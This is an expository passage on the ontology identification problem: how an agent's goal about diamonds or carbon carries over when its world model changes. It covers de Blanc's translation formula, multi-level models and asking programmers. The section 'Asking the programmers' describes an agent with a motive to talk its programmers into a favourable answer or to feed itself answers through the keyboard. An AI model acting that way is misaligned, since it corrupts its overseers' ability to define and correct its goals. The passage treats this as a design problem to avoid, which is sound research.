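Suppose an agent's model contains indivisible atoms, and W counts carbon atoms bonded to four others. After some experiments, the agent adopts a model made of nuclei and electrons. By common sense, a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and a bond is a pair of shared electrons. Utility rebinding means applying the goal to the corresponding objects in the new model. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because its hypotheses and W are fixed in terms of classical atoms.

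An agent also wouldn't choose to rebind its goal if its designers had left out a rule for doing so. Hibbard proved that, under some assumptions, an agent that changes its own program only for a strict improvement never changes it. The agent judges every change by its present utility function, so if its goal is about indivisible atoms, it sees no advantage in switching to a goal about nuclei. The designers must therefore make the rule for rebinding part of the goal from the start.

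Even a good rule has to settle cases that the old model didn't distinguish. Carbon-14, with six protons and eight neutrons, forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old goal referred to "carbon", and the agent can't find out by experiment whether that included carbon-14. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which matters to an agent that wants its diamonds to last but doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts today.

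Arbital compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only adult humans and rocks can use the word "person" without difficulty. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide whether the word covers a creature with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions settles that question, so it involves a choice of values. Arbital suggests that researchers might separate out a formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind "carbon" in a world where carbon-12 was the only isotope.

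Models can also change in other ways. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the ontology identification problem is several problems of different difficulty. Some changes alter only the level of detail. An old category may then reduce neatly to new parts, several different structures may realise it, or the two models may have no common measure. Other changes keep the level of detail but alter the context. Pärnpuu also describes goals that prove to have no object, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

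### De Blanc's translation between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a candidate formula for utility rebinding in a limited class of models. Arbital's later claim that nobody has any candidate formula is therefore too strong.

De Blanc's models are machines with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the machine receives the agent's action x, moves to a new state and produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each move between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both use the same actions and observations.

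The programmers understand the old model and have given each of its states a utility U. To carry U over to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them, written U∘φ.

The map should depend only on how the models behave, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the two models are the same machine with different labels, φ should match the states exactly, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. De Blanc therefore introduces a second map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. To predict an action in the new model, we could translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply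 the action there and translate the result back with ψ. De Blanc chooses the two maps that make such predictions as accurate as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. The first two terms measure how well the old model predicts the new model's moves and observations, and the last two measure the reverse. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

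De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search that started from random maps and improved them step by step gave this result as the best of ten runs:

| New square | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
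|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as expected. The last row, which isn't in the paper, applies the same map to a different goal.

A move right from square 3 shows how the formula scores these maps. In the new model, this move always leads to square 4. The map φ places new square 3 at old square 2 with probability 0.503 and at old square 3 with probability 0.496. Moving right from these leads to old squares 3 and 4. The map ψ sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and always sends old square 4 to new square 5. The translated prediction therefore gives the true outcome, new square 4, a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. This adds about 1.5 bits to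 a total of about 10 bits for all the terms.

De Blanc observes that the two maps nearly undo each other. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but mapping new square 3 to the old model and back gives square 3 only 28 per cent of the time.

### The closed box again

De Blanc's formula also gives a sensible answer for some programs that print identical percepts. For example, after the lid of the closed box has locked, the old model might be the bit program, which has two states, diamond and ashes. Waiting leaves both unchanged, and pressing the button turns diamond into ashes. If the new model is the inverted program, matching its 0 to "diamond" and its 1 to "ashes" gives a total divergence of zero. The opposite match gives zero probability to what happens when the agent presses the button, which makes the divergence infinite. The formula therefore moves the goal to the correct digit,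 even though the camera shows the same lid in both states. However, it would just as easily move the goal to a digit that only records whether the button has been pressed.

The vanishing program causes more trouble. After the lid locks, it has a single state, which φ must match to "diamond" with some probability p. The old model has four combinations of state and action. Only waiting with a diamond leads to a diamond, and the other three lead to ashes. The cost in bits is therefore

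$$-\log_2 p-3\log_2(1-p),$$

which is lowest when p is 1/4. The formula values the empty box at a quarter of a diamond. If we gave the agent a third action that did nothing, p would rise to 1/3, although nothing about the box had changed. This value doesn't affect the choice between waiting and pressing, but it could matter if the agent were able to trade the box for something else.

The formula always returns some map, even if the old goal has no counterpart in the new model, so it would return a substitute for Pärnpuu's missing sister. Kosoy's later proposal for hidden rewards is stricter and would rule out the vanishing program.

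De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. If the old model has 100 yes-or-no variables and the new one has 120, φ has 2²²⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁶. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and new sensors or motors. He also notes that the method treats uncertainty about which model is true separately from uncertainty about the world's state within a model. He says we might prefer a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent generalises to the rest.

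A map between features can be far smaller than a map between states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation from the features of a very capable model to those that a human uses. A linear map from 120 features to 100 has only 12,000 numbers. But the paper assumes that the capable model's features can be translated this way.

### Wings, atoms and nuclei in one model

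The discussion so far has assumed that one complete model replaces another. A realistic agent would instead have a multi-level map, a single model that describes the same things at several levels of detail. It would think about wings when it designed an aeroplane, atoms when it did chemistry and nuclei when it built a reactor, while knowing that the wings are made of atoms.

For a diamond maximiser, this could save a lot of work. A two-gram diamond contains about 10²³ atoms. The agent could record "diamond, two grams" and calculate the number of atoms from the mass, without representing any of them. But W would then have to read the upper level too, and the agent may reorganise that level just because it finds a more efficient way to calculate. According to Arbital, such changes are likely well before the agent discovers new physics.

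A goal defined at the upper level can also survive changes at lower levels. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems agents face when they are part of the world they model, suggests that we could keep our values when physicists replaced atoms with quantum fields because everything people value exists only in high-level models. A footnote adds that we would also like to know what happens to values when the high level changes.

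The levels don't always agree. In an everyday model, a diamond is permanent, but chemistry implies that at ordinary pressure it is very slowly turning into graphite. Such a conflict may be harmless, since the upper level is only approximate, or it may mean that one of the levels needs correcting. According to *Embedded Agency*, standard probability theory gives no good account of how an agent should move or translate between levels.

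Yudkowsky thought that even a prior over models with two levels would be major progress. He suggested half adders as a possible test case. A half adder is a circuit that adds two bits, so its upper level is addition and its lower level is a pair of logic gates. He set three requirements:

- The agent can fill in only part of the lower level, as when it examines a few thousand atoms of a stone.
- The models can include chance.
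- There is a general language for such models, with a prior that the agent updates on evidence, instead of one two-level map that someone has built by hand.

Researchers have since formalised parts of this. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines maps from the states of a detailed causal model to those of a coarser one. In one of its examples, the detailed model lists the pixels of an image, and the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap, so no change to the pixels corresponds to setting just one of the counts. A single count for both halves together avoids the problem. *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (2018) defines when a coarse probabilistic model is consistent with a detailed one, and studies how to use detailed evidence in the coarse model. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes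 a framework in which each high-level action stands for a program of low-level actions. Like de Blanc's method, this framework tests whether each level can imitate the other, but it requires a logical match instead of a close one. All three papers keep the levels as separate models with a map between them.

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) put both levels into one model. They first show why a causal graph can't do this. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y the temperature and Z the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. X determines Y, so once we know X, learning Y gives no further information about Z. But a graph with arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z implies that Y and Z can still be related when X is known. The researchers prove that no other arrangement of arrows fits all the independence facts either.

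Their alternative starts from a set of independent factors, such as the energy of each particle and the thermometer's error. Every variable at every level is a function of these factors. The history of a variable is, roughly, the set of factors it depends on. The history of temperature includes every particle's energy, while the history of the thermometer's error includes only that error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the histories of two variables have no factors in common exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The same holds when we condition on a third variable, although conditioning can enlarge a history. For example, if we learn that two coins landed the same way up, each coin's history then includes both coins.

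This meets Yudkowsky's requirement about chance but not the other two. Temperature is a function of the factors, so the model has to include every particle before it can include temperature. The theory can be used to work out which variables are independent in a given space, but not which spaces an agent should consider probable.

Two other proposals come closer to filling in only part of the lower level. *Research Agenda* describes predicting one company's future by modelling the whole economy and then working out the effect on that company alone. *Condensation* explains Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which stores information in something like tagged notebooks. To answer a question, a clerk fetches only the notebooks with a matching tag, and the best arrangement keeps the amount fetched small. Notebooks on fluid mechanics and population growth would share a third on differential equations.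 Such a system could answer a question about a stone's mass without fetching its atoms. But someone must first supply the variables that condensation organises, along with their probabilities. None of these formalisms provides the prior over two-level models that Yudkowsky asked for.

### Asking the programmers

Searching by description or by cause can return several matches, and the agent could then ask its programmers which one they meant. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that carbon-14 diamonds count. One plan makes 100 ordinary diamonds and another makes 180 from carbon-14. If the agent averages over the two possibilities, it values the second plan at 108 diamonds and chooses it, with a 40 per cent chance of making nothing of value. If it asks first, it can expect 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 100 = 148 diamonds, so asking is worth up to 40 diamonds.

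However, the agent has to treat the answer as evidence of what the programmers already meant. If the answer itself determined what counts as a diamond, "yes" would be worth 180 diamonds and "no" 100, so the agent would have a reason to talk the programmers into saying yes. Arbital therefore calls for an analysis showing that an agent would treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact and would have no motive to influence how anyone identifies them.

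The agent must also notice when it needs to ask a question. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* discusses a classifier that is supposed to recognise tanks in photographs but can separate its training examples by brightness. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the classifier would probably learn it first. Research on learning by asking questions usually aims to find a boundary with as few questions as possible. A learner that was already confident about brightness might not ask anything. Taylor (2016) lists identifying such ambiguities first among eight open research topics.

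Then the agent has to find the programmers. Arbital suggests that a description might also work for them, such as "the agents that caused the AI's code". But new physics can disrupt the agent's idea of a programmer along with its idea of diamond, so it would no longer know whom to ask. The designers could instead define the programmers as whatever sends messages through a particular webcam or keyboard. The agent could then send itself the answer it wants, and it wouldn't know what to do if someone replaced the keyboard. Arbital doesn't resolve this regress and advises designers to record it as an assumption their system depends on.

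The regress may do less harm if models change gradually. If an update to the agent's physics leaves its high-level category of people intact, the agent can still find the programmers and ask them about carbon. The programmers could also inspect each update themselves, if they can read them fast enough. According to Arbital, ontology identification is one of the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice, at least if the AI carries out orders using known algorithms and its representation doesn't change suddenly.

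### A toy problem

Arbital proposes starting with a much smaller version of the whole task. An agent learns a model of a simple environment in a readable language, such as a dynamic Bayesian network. Its goal concerns something it doesn't sense directly, such as the cause of the cause of its observations. A program has to find that thing in whatever model the agent has learned, and the agent then has to pursue the goal.

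Hibbard had already come close to this, since his hidden variable r is the cause of a cause of what his agent observes. He argued that the agent would learn its model, but did not build an agent that learned and acted.

At the next stage, new information changes the model, and the agent has to adjust its goal smoothly to match the new model. De Blanc's corridor is a small example, although he wrote both models by hand. A full solution would be a program that finds the goal in a learned model and finds it again after the agent learns a better one.

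The last stage adds environments in which it is unclear how the model should represent the relevant objects, so the result depends on how the learning program started. De Blanc saw a mild form of this when different random starting points led his search to different maps. The agent would have to act well while several models remained possible, each with its own candidate for the goal. Arbital also calls for a theoretical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power, to show that a goal of this kind can do everything an ordinary utility function can and that an agent could pass it on intact to the successors it builds.
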